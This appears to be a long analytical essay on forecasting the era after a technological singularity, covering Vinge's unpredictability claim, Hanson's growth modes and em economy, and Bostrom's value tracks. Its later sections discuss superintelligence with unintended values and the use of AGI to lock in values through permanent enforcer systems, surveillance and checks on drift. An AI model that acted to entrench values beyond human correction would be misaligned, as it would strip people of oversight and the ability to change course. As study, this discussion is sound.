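Invented numbers show how far apart the two kinds of prediction can be. Suppose that before each of the grandmaster's moves the amateur can narrow the choice down to two that seem equally likely. If the game lasts 40 moves, her chance of predicting all of them is

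(½)⁴⁰ ≈ 1 in 1.1 trillion

Each move leaves her with one bit of uncertainty, so the whole game leaves her with 40 bits. Now suppose that the grandmaster wins 99 such games out of 100. Her uncertainty about whether he will win is

0.99 × log₂(1/0.99) + 0.01 × log₂(1/0.01) ≈ 0.014 + 0.066 = 0.08 bits

A weaker player facing a stronger one knows almost nothing about how the game will unfold, but she can be almost certain that she will lose. The proof that she cannot foresee her opponent's moves is correct, but it does not show that she can foresee nothing.

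The amateur's confidence that the grandmaster will win depends on knowing that he wants to win, that he is much better than his opponent, and that the rules are fixed. If he is playing his young daughter and wants her to enjoy the game, the forecast fails. If he is playing another grandmaster of equal strength, his chance of winning is one half, leaving draws aside, and the amateur has one bit of uncertainty about the result in addition to her uncertainty about the moves. She can still be sure that there will never be more than 32 pieces on the board, because that follows from the rules, whoever is playing.

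The comparison with chess is weakest in its fixed rules, because a singularity is a change in the rules. A superintelligence may find options that no human knew existed, as if the grandmaster could invent new pieces. With more options, and the skill to choose among them, it should reach its goal more reliably, though by stranger means. Those means matter to the people they affect. The amateur can predict that the grandmaster will win, but not which pieces the grandmaster will sacrifice. If a superintelligence doesn't care about human lives, a forecast that it will reach its goal may leave out what people most want to know, which is whether they will survive.

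The chess example suggests that a forecaster can predict the broad outcome if one agent is far stronger than all its rivals and she knows what that agent wants. Both conditions are facts about the start of the era, and the example does not help her find out whether they hold. Bostrom starts from much the same idea when he argues that the values of those in control decide what follows.

### Harder or impossible

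Few people deny that a singularity would make prediction harder. Bostrom wrote that if nothing could be known about what comes after it, nobody would have any reason to try to make the singularity go well, because nobody could anticipate the consequences of their actions.

This is a serious problem for Vinge, who also thought that humans have the freedom to set the initial conditions, though the strong claim could still be true even if its conclusion is unwelcome. If the conditions matter but nobody can know how, that freedom is of very little use. Vinge seems to have felt this himself, since he told Hanson that if the takeoff is soft, it is "a matter of life and death" to speculate about what superhumans might be like.

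Sandberg objected to how the claim affects discussion. Broderick quotes him as complaining that many discussions end with the statement that "we cannot predict anything about the post singularity world", much as religious believers end an argument by appealing to the will of God. Hanson repeated the complaint and added that many of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked people who tried to analyse what happens after the singularity. According to Broderick, though, Sandberg was criticising one particular idea of the singularity, in which people turn into something completely different and unknowable. He listed the prediction horizon, the date after which things get too weird to follow, as a separate idea, and this was closer to what Vinge said he had meant. In either case, the complaint is about how people use the claim, and they could misuse it in this way even if it were correct.

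Prediction always gets harder the further ahead a forecast looks. The strong claim also requires a particular date that adds further difficulty to any forecast made before it about what comes after. Hanson came closest to stating this requirement when he asked for an argument that such a date exists, not just reminders that prediction is hard.

The speed of change is the best candidate explanation for the extra difficulty. If a few years after the transition bring as much change as a million years otherwise would, forecasting ten years ahead becomes as hard as forecasting the very distant future. This would make prediction much harder but not impossible, because the difficulty is of the ordinary kind, only packed into a shorter time. The extra difficulty would be smaller if the transition were slow. It would also be smaller for features that change little even over very long periods, such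 as the limits set by physics.

In another message of July 1998, Hanson questioned a correspondent's claim that, if a singularity came in between, Hanson's own forecasts about 2098 would be essentially no better than those an ancestor might have made in 1898. He listed things that both he and the ancestor could have estimated, including how many descendants the ancestor would have in 2098 and their typical weight, lifespan and most common religion. He argued that to do better he only had to give a higher probability to whatever turned out to be right, which he could do by spreading his guesses more widely, without ruling anything out.

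The weight of the descendants is another example, again with invented numbers. The ancestor gives a probability of 0.999 to a typical weight between 40 and 100 kilograms and 0.001 to anything else. Hanson has heard of brain emulation, so he gives 0.95 to that range and 0.05 to anything else. If most of the descendants turn out to be programs without bodies, he has given the truth 50 times as much probability as his ancestor did. If they still have human bodies, he has done slightly worse, with 0.95 against 0.999. More knowledge therefore does not guarantee a better forecast, although Hanson's wording suggests that it does. It improves forecasts on average, if the forecaster uses it well. That is still enough to cast doubt on the idea that a century of learning about minds, machines and economics has taught us nothing about the world after a singularity.

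### How Vinge narrowed the claim

By the time the open debate began on 6 September 1998, Vinge had already weakened the claim he was prepared to defend. In his written replies he reduced it to two points: superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He called this milder claim "very credible", though his intuition still favoured the strong version.

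Hanson wrote on 7 September that Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" was not meant literally, though Vinge for some reason still liked the word. Hanson found little to object to in the new wording and turned to how fast the change would come.

On 16 September Vinge sent the list a short statement in which he repeated his two points and said that, beyond them, the form of the post-human environment was "not at all specified or restricted". He enjoyed speculating about it, usually after admitting that he had no business doing so, and his speculations often contradicted one another. But he thought some scenarios were more likely than others and ranked several of them, starting with a very hard takeoff spread across a network of many small processors, then a future with no singularity because people never learn to manage complex software.

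Hanson replied "O.K. Uncle" and conceded that he had been wrong to expect a specific concept and analysis that people could discuss. He said that by "singularity", Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when we get superhumans. In Hanson's view, Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast, but was not willing to elaborate on or defend them.

Part of this was unfair. Vinge had warned that his university work might keep his contributions slow or brief, and Hanson had told the list so on 2 September. Yudkowsky had also already protested that Vinge was busy and that a supporter's analysis should count too. But Hanson was right about the content, because a claim that allows any outcome in the next era cannot turn out to be wrong about it. The milder wording is also hard to test, because nobody has said how to measure whether one kind of progress is less understandable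 than another.

Another exchange that month concerned who would be making the predictions. Michael Lorrey suggested on the list that a singularity is like a horizon, which always stays ahead of the traveller. He argued that people will see further as they enhance their own intelligence, so they will never reach a point where they cannot understand their own world. In the selection by Finney and colleagues, Vinge agrees that someone who became more than human would see it that way. He kept the word "singularity" because he thought the change would probably be as great as the difference between a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, and a human. It might also be too great for the same person to exist before and after. A child develops from a four-cell embryo, but it would be odd to describe the child as an embryo that has seen past its horizon.

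If Lorrey is right, forecasts will improve as the transition approaches, at least for people who enhance themselves. That improvement is of limited use to anyone who has to act now, and of no use if the transition takes only hours.

Vinge attached a 1996 sketch of a post-human world to his replies. In it, billions of linked reasoning systems, many of them superhuman, merge into very large minds to work on hard problems, then break up again into minds as small as a human's. They compete, but the losers' knowledge is not lost, much as bacteria exchange genes and employees of a failed company take their skills elsewhere. He offered the sketch as one possible "flavor of unknowability". It is quite specific about how the minds are organised and how they compete, but leaves unclear what it would be like to be one of them.

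### What survives of the argument

The argument that a weaker mind cannot predict a stronger one still holds for particular inventions. Anyone who could describe a superintelligence's invention in full working detail would already have invented it. I. J. Good expected to foresee only about one generation of machines ahead for much the same reason. Forecasters can sometimes predict a goal that inventors will reach, such as cheaper energy, but not the design that will achieve it.

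The limit on imagining experience also remains, despite Hanson's point about abstract thought, because a person can understand every fact about how a bat finds its way by sound and still not know what that feels like. Bostrom rejected general unpredictability but accepted that posthumans could, in this sense, be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish.

Another difficulty is that a forecaster can only list the eras she has concepts for, and the one that comes may not be on her list. She can allow for this by setting aside some probability for eras that nobody has thought of. Suppose she sets aside 0.3 and divides the other 0.7 according to the invented table with four starting conditions. Before she knows the starting condition, era 1 has a probability of 0.7 × 0.25 ≈ 0.18. If she learns that one government controls the technology, the probability rises to 0.7 × 0.85 ≈ 0.60. Learning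 the starting condition more than triples the probability of era 1, even with 0.3 set aside.

Vinge's strong claim amounts to reserving nearly all probability for outcomes that nobody today can describe. The 1998 comments give no method for deciding how much to reserve, and the amount should vary by subject. It should be large for institutions, because the new era may have arrangements that no human language has a word for. Forecasts of broad features don't need this reserve, because the question can be phrased so that the answers cover every case. For example, even in an era nobody today could describe, the next civilisation will either use more energy than the present one or it will not.

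## The view that the causing technology and ordinary economics allow a forecast

The growth rate of the economy is one of those broad features. Vinge never persuaded Robin Hanson that forecasts must stop at the transition, and Hanson has tried to estimate this rate and to predict much else about the next era. He first looks at how earlier eras began and uses the pattern to estimate how fast the economy will grow in the next one. Then he picks a technology that could cause such a change, assumes that it arrives, and works out the consequences with ordinary economic theory.

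### Growth modes

The first step is to treat history as a series of growth modes, periods in which the world economy doubles at roughly constant intervals. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised through 2000) fits such modes to estimates of world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Nobody recorded world product for most of history, so the economic historian Brad De Long inferred it from population, since for a long time extra output mostly fed extra people and did little to raise living standards.

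The simplest version of the model adds up several exponential curves. Suppose an old sector of 1,000 units doubles every 900 years, and a new sector of 1 unit doubles every 15 years. At first the new sector makes almost no difference to total growth, but after about 150 years it is as large as the old one, and from then on it largely determines how fast the economy grows. Hanson therefore expects a new mode to exist on a small scale long before it noticeably affects the growth of the whole economy. He points to scientific journals as a possible trace of the industrial mode. Their number has doubled about every 15 years since about 1750, when the economy took around a century to double.

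Four such curves fit the data with an average error of 1.8 per cent, but one of them, with a doubling time of 58 years, has no obvious meaning. Hanson prefers a version with three modes, in which he combines the old mode *x* and the new mode *y* by the formula

(*x*ᵃ + *y*ᵃ)^(1/*a*)

If *a* is 1, this is the plain sum. A larger *a* makes the new mode take over more sharply, and a smaller one makes the change more gradual. The table gives his results, with the growth of animal brains added as an earlier mode for comparison.

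| Mode | Doubling time | Times faster than the mode before |
|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 152 |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 |

The last doubling time looks wrong, because the world economy takes about 15 years to double. Hanson attributes this to the change from farming to industry, which he says has been very gradual and is only about half complete, so he expects growth to keep rising until the economy doubles every six years or so. There is little sign of this yet. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) reports that world product took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019.

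### From 15 years to a week or a month

In his 2008 essay for IEEE Spectrum, Hanson wrote that each new mode had grown between 60 and 250 times as fast as the one before. If the pattern held, an economy that now doubles in 15 years would soon double in "somewhere from a week to a month". The division gives a different answer. Fifteen years are about 5,480 days, so

5,480 ÷ 250 ≈ 22 days

5,480 ÷ 60 ≈ 91 days

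That is three weeks to three months. The 2008 essay does not explain the gap, but an earlier one probably accounts for it. Finney (2004), in *Robin Hanson*, forwarded to a mailing list an essay in which Hanson starts from a doubling time of six years, which he thinks industry is heading for. He predicts that the economy will double every 7 to 16 days in the next growth mode. Dividing six years by 250 and by 60 gives about 9 and 37 days, close to a week and a month.

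If this is how he reached the figure, he combined two inconsistent estimates of industry's doubling time. The factor of 60 comes from dividing farming's 900 years by 15, so it already assumes that industry doubles every 15 years. Using 15 years throughout gives a forecast of 22 to 91 days, while using the fitted 6.3 years throughout gives about 9 to 16 days.

The choice of formula makes a much larger difference. In the version with four added curves, the next doubling time could be anything from about 18 days to four years. Hanson's preferred formula fits the data only a little better, with a total squared error 8.5 per cent smaller, so the historical record hardly distinguishes between a next era in which the economy doubles every nine days and one in which it doubles every four years. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), which first announced the idea, gave a range of one month to four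 years. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 2000, December revision) says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days.

The dates are even less certain, ranging from 1963 to 2162 depending on the version of the model and on which earlier growth mode the industrial one is assumed to match in number of doublings. Hanson also checked what his models would have predicted from data up to 1900. The four-curve version predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, and the actual figure was 37-fold. The preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth, because it dated the change to industry 40 years later than it did when fitted to the full data. Its estimate of the new doubling time was almost the same with either set of data, so Hanson concluded that growth rates are easier to estimate than dates.

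By 1900, though, industry was already well under way, so a harder test is to imagine a forecaster in 1700. She knows about farming, hunting and the growth of brains, and expects the next jump in growth to resemble the earlier two. She divides farming's doubling time of 909 years by the earlier speedups of 246 and 152, and predicts that the next economy will double every 3.7 to 6 years. Today's economy doubles every 15 years, so her prediction is too short by a factor of 2.5 to 4. A rival who expected growth to continue as before would have been wrong by a factor of 60. The method does well here, although the three growth modes she used were chosen in hindsight.

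### Few transitions and poor data

Two economic transitions are a very small sample, and the growth of brains adds a third case of a different kind. Hanson answered in 2008 that it would be foolish to expect every pattern to continue, and also foolish to ignore the ones we see. He later wrote that the opening the magazine printed was bolder than the one in the last draft he had sent. In his draft, he wrote that the next change "may" come and might be just as dramatic as the agricultural and industrial revolutions, but in the printed version he expected something more dramatic.

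The ancient data are also poor. For the period before 10,000 BC, Hanson uses only two population estimates, about 10,000 people two million years ago and about half a million around 750,000 BC. Even a tenfold error in the first estimate would leave growth much slower than under farming. Growth from 10,000 to 4 million people takes 8.6 doublings of roughly 230,000 years each. If the starting number was 1,000, the doubling time falls to about 167,000 years, and if it was 100,000, it rises to about 376,000. But we cannot tell from two estimates whether growth was steady between them, and without steady growth there is no hunting mode to compare with farming.

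In *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson conceded that the data on the early eras are bad and looked for a prediction that other evidence could test. His model implied that growth accelerated smoothly from around 100,000 years ago until farming was near full speed about 5,000 years ago, whereas many people had suggested that human behaviour changed suddenly about 50,000 years ago. He thought the latest archaeology supported his model. The archaeology is independent evidence, but it concerns changes in behaviour, which need not follow the growth of output. Smooth acceleration also fits poorly with his original paper, in which farming replaced hunting sharply.

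Roodman doubts that there are separate modes at all. In his model, growth speeds up continuously as the economy gets larger:

growth rate = *s* × *y*ᴮ

where *y* is world product and *s* is a constant. He also allows for random shocks, and estimates *B* at 0.55. Each time the economy doubles, its growth rate therefore rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. On a suitable graph the agricultural and industrial revolutions become gentle waves around a straight line. The same line reaches infinity, in a median year of 2047.

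Roodman knows that this is physically impossible. He takes the result to mean that output may still increase enormously, or collapse, and that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest. He also points out that Hanson's added curves imply the processes behind every economic revolution were already present in our ape-like ancestors. Hanson also considers an explanation that would avoid this implication, in which a new growth mode becomes possible only once the economy reaches a certain size.

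Neither side can settle the matter by showing that its curve fits the data. A comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* points out that every model "fits" unless the modeller specifies how errors arise. Roodman does specify this, but his data are similarly poor. Both models allow for growth much faster than today's within this century, but they differ on what follows. Hanson expects growth to settle at a new steady rate, and so expects an era with a character of its own, whereas in Roodman's model growth never reaches a steady rate.

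### Why one invention is rarely enough

Growth curves don't identify a cause. Hanson (1998) asked in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* what a technology would have to do to make growth explode, and found the conditions hard to meet.

In his model, capital is anything that helps to produce what people want, including skills. Technology determines which investment projects are possible, and so the demand for capital. Human nature determines the supply. People prefer to consume now, and if they expect to be richer later they need a higher return before they will save:

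return to investors = impatience + growth of consumption per person = 3% + 2% = 5%

Hanson assumes that investors receive half of what their projects earn, because other people copy their ideas, so the projects must earn 10 per cent in total. If *s* is the share of capital that people use to make more capital, the return that the worst funded project must earn works out as

total return = (3% − 1.4%) ÷ (0.5 − *s*)

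where 1.4 per cent is population growth. In 1995 *s* was about 0.34, which gives the 10 per cent. At 0.45, the return is 32 per cent and consumption per person grows by 13 per cent a year. At 0.49, the figures are 160 per cent and 77 per cent. The economy therefore has a slow mode, in which better technology mostly makes people save more, and a fast mode near the ceiling of 0.5, in which growth can be enormous.

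Hanson concluded that no single technology was likely to produce very fast growth quickly, but that all technologies together might do so around 2150 if past trends continued. Investors fund projects until the last one is barely worth the money, so growth depends on that worst project. An invention that makes a few excellent projects even better leaves growth unchanged, and competitors use up the extra profit in a race to be first. Bottlenecks also limit what one invention can do. Even if electricity cost nothing to generate, consumers would save little at first, because most of their bill pays for transporting it.

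*Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) describes the economist Charles Jones's version of the bottleneck argument, in which the weakest links in the chain of production limit output. A person at a desk now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s but is not 100 million times more productive, and American economic growth has stayed at about 2 per cent a year.

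When Finney forwarded the 2004 essay, he asked how Hanson could reconcile this pessimism with his forecast that computers might soon double the economy every week or two. One answer is that most of the world's income goes to labour, so a machine able to do nearly all human work would improve almost every project, including the worst. Another is that the formula only works while population growth stays below 3 per cent a year, and workers that a factory can copy would multiply far faster. The date of 2150 therefore applies to an economy in which people remain the scarce input.

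### Why wages rise first and then fall

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* removes that limit. Machines take over some of workers' tasks and make the remaining tasks more valuable. Hanson's 2008 essay gives the example of mass-produced cars, which lowered the pay of saddle makers but raised that of machinists and car designers. So far the second effect has been larger for workers as a whole.

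In the model, output *Y* depends on general technology *A*, labour *L*, ordinary computers *M* and all other capital *K*:

*Y* = *A* *L*^α *K*^β *M*^γ

Labour here means human workers plus the machines that can replace them. Nobody builds such machines while they cost more than people. Meanwhile, cheaper ordinary computers raise output, and wages rise with output per person. Once a machine can do the same work for the same money, employers have no reason to pay a human more than the machine costs. From then on, wages fall with the price of computers, which in Hanson's example halves every two years.

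The growth rate changes at the same point:

growth of *Y* = (growth of *A* + α × growth of human population + γ × fall in computer prices) ÷ (1 − β − γ)

Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. General technology improves by 1 per cent a year, population grows by 1.5 per cent, and a price that halves every two years falls at a rate of about 34.7 per cent a year. Before intelligent machines, this gives

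(1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 34.7) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) ≈ 4.3 per cent

Afterwards, computers do the work that people did, so labour's 0.25 moves from α to γ:

(1 + 0.27 × 34.7) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) ≈ 45 per cent

The doubling time falls from 16 years to 18 months. If people still want some services from other humans, and human labour keeps a weight of 0.05, the doubling time is 27 months and wages rise with the economy again. So whether wages recover depends partly on what the owners of capital want. People without a wage could still become rich if they owned some of that capital.

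Hanson calls his estimates conservative because he assumes that technology improves no faster when the economy grows faster. In a variation where people learn by producing, lowering the weight of human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 there is no steady growth rate. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects to this sensitivity to small changes in later models of explosive growth, which require that returns to capital do not diminish. The objection does not apply to Hanson's main version, which assumes diminishing returns. But that version's assumption that producers can make any amount of capital instantly is not conservative.

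The first step of Hanson's method predicted a doubling time of a week to a month, and this model gives one 18 to 78 times as long. He wrote in 2004 that simple models can easily allow a month or a week, but they need bolder assumptions to do so. Standard theory supports growth ten times faster fairly well, once machines can replace workers. The main evidence for growth a hundred times faster is still the pattern of past growth modes.

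### A world of copied brains

None of this requires the machines to be copies of people. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* reports that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth if capital of any kind can replace labour very effectively. Hanson has to assume a particular kind of machine to say more than this about the next era.

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson assumes that brain emulations, or "ems", are the first cheap human-level AI. He had explained this choice in 2004, arguing that writing intelligent software might take centuries because progress was so slow, while scanning and simulating brains would probably succeed within about fifty years. Some people doubt that brain emulation can succeed at all. The economist Arnold Kling argued in Econlib (2008) that a brain depends on everything its body has experienced, so an emulator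 could not make his body catch a baseball. A reader replied that it could if it sent the same signals down the spinal cord as his brain does.

If ems come first, the forecast depends on how cheaply they can be copied. In 2008 Hanson guessed that the first emulation might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy only millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. Investors would make more ems as long as an em earned more than it cost to run. As the labour supply grew, wages would fall to near the cost of the computer hardware. The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing the book in Econlib (2016), noted that this is Thomas Malthus's theory of population. Although the theory has failed for humans for centuries, it would work for minds that can multiply faster than output grows.

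Low wages and high speed would then shape how ems live. In *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, published by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Hanson says ems would typically run 1,000 times faster than humans. A delay of a tenth of a second would feel to them like 100 seconds, so ems that need to talk to one another would have good reason to live close together. He expects that all humans would have to retire and that ems would live in a few very dense cities, leaving most of the Earth to humans, at least for a while.

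Employers would repeatedly copy the most productive workers, and most ems would descend from a few hundred people. Many would end or retire after a few hours' work. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* gives the book's baseline as an economy that doubles at least every month. Monthly doubling for two years would make it about 17 million times larger.

Some parts of this forecast need emulation, and others would follow from any worker that is cheap to copy.

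| Part of the forecast | What it needs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Labour supply grows very fast | Cheap copyable workers | Nobody has to raise and educate each one |
| Wages fall to near the cost of running a copy | Cheap copyable workers and competition | Another copy will do the job for less |
| Workers crowd into dense cities | Fast copyable workers that often confer | Delays seem longer to faster minds |
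| A few originals supply most workers | Cheap copyable workers | Employers copy whichever is best |
| Workers have friends, careers and human habits | Emulation | Only a copied brain begins with a person's memories and motives |

The last row supplies much of the book's detail but is also the weakest. Hanson often reasons that ems will do what humans do because they are copies of humans. Caplan objected, also in Econlib (2016), that employers would copy the most robot-like people, humble workaholics with hardly any private life. He concluded that most of the book's detail is roughly the opposite of what would happen. Hanson had suggested in 2008 that the em world might consist mainly of trillions of copies of a few very docile minds. Such strong selection would make an economy of ems more like one run by other kinds of AI, and Caplan also thought that Hanson exaggerated the difference between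 the two.

### If another kind of AI comes first

Hanson replied to this possibility in *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, on Overcoming Bias. New technologies often don't fully replace old ones. Steel replaced wood in many structures, but builders still use a lot of wood. An old technology tends to survive longer when its uses and designs are more varied, and mental work is extremely varied. Humans might still lose most of this work because their brains cannot move to better hardware, but ems would run on the same computers as other software. Hanson argued that when ems arrived, they would take back many of the jobs that humans had recently lost.

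He added that the scenario would still be fairly relevant if ems earned only 10 per cent of world income soon after they appeared. In the book he had expected his analysis to inform at least 30 per cent of future situations usefully if his main assumptions held, and at least 5 per cent whether they held or not. He now put the chance that the book would be a useful guide at 80 per cent. The earlier figures are hard to compare with this one, because they are shares of situations and it is the probability that the book will be useful in some period. He left open how large a share of income ems must earn, and how soon.

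The reply makes it more plausible that ems would find work once they appear, but other AI would shape the era until then. By Hanson's count, the hunting, farming and industrial economies have each doubled roughly seven to ten times. If an AI economy doubles every month and lasts for ten doublings, it ends after ten months, and ems that arrive five years after it began play no part in it. If it doubles every 18 months, it lasts 15 years, and the same ems arrive a third of the way through. The faster the growth Hanson predicts, the more his description of the next era depends on whether ems or other AI come first.

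The order of inventions should also affect how sudden the transition is. Hanson calls emulation all-or-nothing because a partial brain emulation is of little use, but a complete one can do almost any human job. Ems would therefore replace people quickly. He expects other software to improve piece by piece and take over jobs more gradually. He thinks it very unlikely that one team will find a few key insights and quickly build a system that beats everything else at nearly all mental tasks. In a proposal he wrote for the funder Open Philanthropy, he treats emulation, a steady accumulation of software tools and a breakthrough in the design of minds as separate cases, and plans a three-year study of the second.

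### With language models in the lead

In 2026 the leading AI systems are language models, which learn from text and other data and do not copy any particular brain, so Hanson's 2004 guess about the order of inventions looks wrong. He was still presenting the em scenario in a recorded talk, *The Age of EM* (Hanson 2026), but he no longer ties the growth forecast to it. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later statement in which he expects an economy dominated by AI, "perhaps in the form of brain emulations, but perhaps also in more alien forms". He predicts a transition of about a decade at some point in the next few centuries, and then a doubling time of a few months or less. This is more cautious than forecasting a doubling time of a week to a month within seventy years.

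Language models don't fit neatly into any of the three cases in his proposal. Progress has come in many steps from several companies, as he expected of software. But one general design now does many kinds of mental work, and in his reply about ems he argued that technologies with such a common core tend to replace their rivals quickly. His prediction of gradual change is therefore less secure for language models than for a collection of separate tools.

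His conclusions about copying apply most directly. A developer can train a model once and run many copies of it. For any job the model does well, the supply of labour is therefore limited mainly by computers and energy. Employers also have reason to use copies of the few best models. No model has to earn a living, so the "wage" is the price its owner charges, and competition should push it towards the running cost. A person who does the same job will find it hard to charge much more.

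This does not yet mean that wages in general will fall. In Hanson's growth model, wages fall when machines can replace people at almost everything, and until then cheaper machines can raise them. He thought a sudden change most likely with ems, because an em is good and bad at the same things as a human. A language model may be far better than people at one task and unreliable at the next. The tasks it does unreliably then become bottlenecks, and people who can do them may earn more for some time. Hanson proposed insurance against the later stage, when machines can do almost everything, in *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance* on Overcoming Bias. A policy might pay out if the share of people in the labour force fell from above 35 per cent to below 10 per cent within ten years.

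The forecast of dense cities is weaker. Language models that exchange messages constantly need to run close together, but a model that works alone can run wherever power is cheap. The book's account of friendships, careers and retirement hardly applies, since a language model has no earlier human life to continue.

Hanson thought the machines' legal status would make little difference to his economic conclusions. Whether they were slaves, free but in debt, or illegal, he expected huge numbers of them to work for very little, because only "global and draconian enforcement" could prevent a black market. That may be right if many governments and companies compete. If one government controlled the supply of advanced computers, it could limit the number of copies and keep their price high, so wages need not fall to the cost of running a machine.

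## The view that values and power at the transition decide what follows

A government that controlled the supply of advanced computers could decide both wages and what the machines work towards. Once machines do nearly all the work, their goals shape everything else. If this is right, forecasts of the next era should start with who will be in charge at the transition and what they want.

### Bostrom's tracks

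Bostrom argued in his 1998 comment on Vinge that people should be able to influence the values of the first superintelligence, because they will either create it or turn into it. Its technology would then give it great power to make the world match those values. He did not expect it to exchange them for worthier ones as it grew more intelligent, because he thought the urge to rebel and find a higher purpose was at most a feature of human psychology. He thought a superintelligence could devote itself to turning the universe into park benches, although he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one that did.

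Bostrom concluded that a fairly short list of hypotheses might cover the future. A forecaster would first list the values that many of the most influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence appears. Each value has an attractor, Bostrom's term for a state of the world that contains as much of that value as possible. According to his track hypothesis, once events start towards an attractor, they will inevitably reach it.

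A forecaster who knew which value would win might still not know which arrangement of matter maximises it. If the rulers want as much pleasure as possible, she would have to work out which physical structures produce the most, and nobody can do that today. She also may not know what living in such a world is like, because the limit on imagining experience applies here too.

He made an exception for accidents. If the builders make a serious mistake, the superintelligence may end up with values that nobody intended. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster is 90 per cent sure which group will build it and what that group wants, and that any group has a 70 per cent chance of giving the machine the values it intends. The probability of the expected track is then

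0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63

Another 0.30 of the probability goes to eras that no group wanted. Events in those eras may still follow a set course, but a forecaster could not identify it by studying the builders' values.

The hypothesis also assumes that the winner will pursue one value as far as possible. A ruling coalition might divide its resources among several values, or its members might want a comfortable world that stays open to change. The list of possible end states would then be much longer and vaguer than Bostrom's examples suggest.

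### What lock-in means

Bostrom did not explain in detail what would keep events on a track for a very long time. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) tries to explain this. It defines a feature of the long-run future as locked in at a certain time if there is notable uncertainty about it before that time and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterwards. In global value lock-in, that feature is the values of the powerful. After it happens, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than before and are very unlikely to adopt others.

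The uncertainty in this definition is that of an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still can't foresee things like the weather or the exact DNA of future people. A forecaster who knows less might think there is a 50 per cent chance that this observer would expect an institution to last. So a value can be locked in without most people knowing it.

Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* gives another definition, under which lock-in makes key aspects of a civilisation almost impossible to change. This leaves out cases where rulers may be able to change course but never want to, especially if somebody designed them not to want to. MacAskill (2025) adds in *Persistent Path-Dependence* that a locked-in society can still change. If the United States or China became the global hegemon, its system of government might change dramatically over time, but the long-run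 future could still be better on average with one country as hegemon than with the other.

The definition based on uncertainty has drawbacks too. It does not clearly distinguish lock-in from ordinary path dependence, because nobody has said how much uncertainty is notable. It also does not distinguish a ruler's rash decision from the settled opinion of a society that has deliberated for centuries and would still listen to a good argument.

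Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would make three things feasible:

1. People could preserve detailed specifications of their values far into the future without losing any information.
2. They could build institutions out of AGI systems that pursue those values competently and faithfully, until something outside stops them or the values themselves require them to stop.
3. If a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could continue for at least millions of years, and perhaps for trillions.

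The arguments about storing information and resisting outside threats seem solid to them, but they are less certain that AI systems will take on the intended values and keep them. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but cannot rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about stability lasting a few million years on Earth, because a civilisation could achieve that by giving up growth and new technology altogether.

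### A constitution with its own enforcer

MacAskill presents the argument as a procedure for an imagined hegemon that wants to make a constitution permanent. The hegemon could be a country, a company, an alliance or a world government.

The hegemon first trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal. The constitution can be very complex, because a mind can interpret it in cases its drafters never considered. People could ask a stored mind what it thinks of a new technology, which they cannot do with the Bible's writers. Building such an enforcer means solving the alignment problem, which is how to make an advanced AI reliably pursue the goals its builders intend. Finnveden and colleagues think the hegemon would face an easy version of this problem. The enforcer needs to be only about as capable as a human, and it can be slow and expensive to build if the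 hegemon can forbid competing systems. Small errors in its values may also be acceptable to people whose alternative is to trust every future generation.

The second step is to give the AGI enough power. Past rulers needed soldiers, police and officials, who might desert them. The AGI could run the country itself, or the hegemon could build all its military and police robots to obey the constitution, stop anyone from making disloyal robots, and refer doubtful cases to the AGI.

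A rough calculation shows what it might cost to assign an AI guard to every person. Finnveden and colleagues report that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight AI chips, which together probably had at least as much computing power as a human brain. That makes

10 × 24 × 365 = $87,600 per person per year

which would be far too much for any government. But they also cite estimates that the price of computation has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. After two decades at the slower rate the guard would cost about $2,400 a year, and after one decade at the faster rate about $290. They suspect that much less surveillance would do, provided it stopped people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

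The hegemon then stores copies of the AGI in many places. Suppose that each copy has a 1 per cent chance of damage at a particular point in its data over some period, and that repairs restore the version found in most copies. The chance that this version is wrong is about 1 in 3,400 with three copies and about 1 in 100,000 with five. It falls exponentially with the number of copies, but only if the copies fail independently. A meteorite can destroy a whole data centre, so the copies have to be far apart, and even then a worldwide war could destroy them all.

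The last step guards against changes in the AGI systems that do the daily work, which have to keep learning. The hegemon occasionally reloads the original to check whether they still follow the constitution. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could call up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton. The original would know nothing about the present world, so whoever briefed it could influence its verdict. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest running several copies, giving each the facts in a different order, and letting them compare conclusions.

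Two countries could use military AI to enforce a treaty if each could verify that the other's AI was loyal to the treaty. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, point out that such agreements could continue even if both countries came to regret them. A country could also bind itself irrevocably to retaliate against an attack, even if retaliating would harm its own interests.

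### Other ways for values to last

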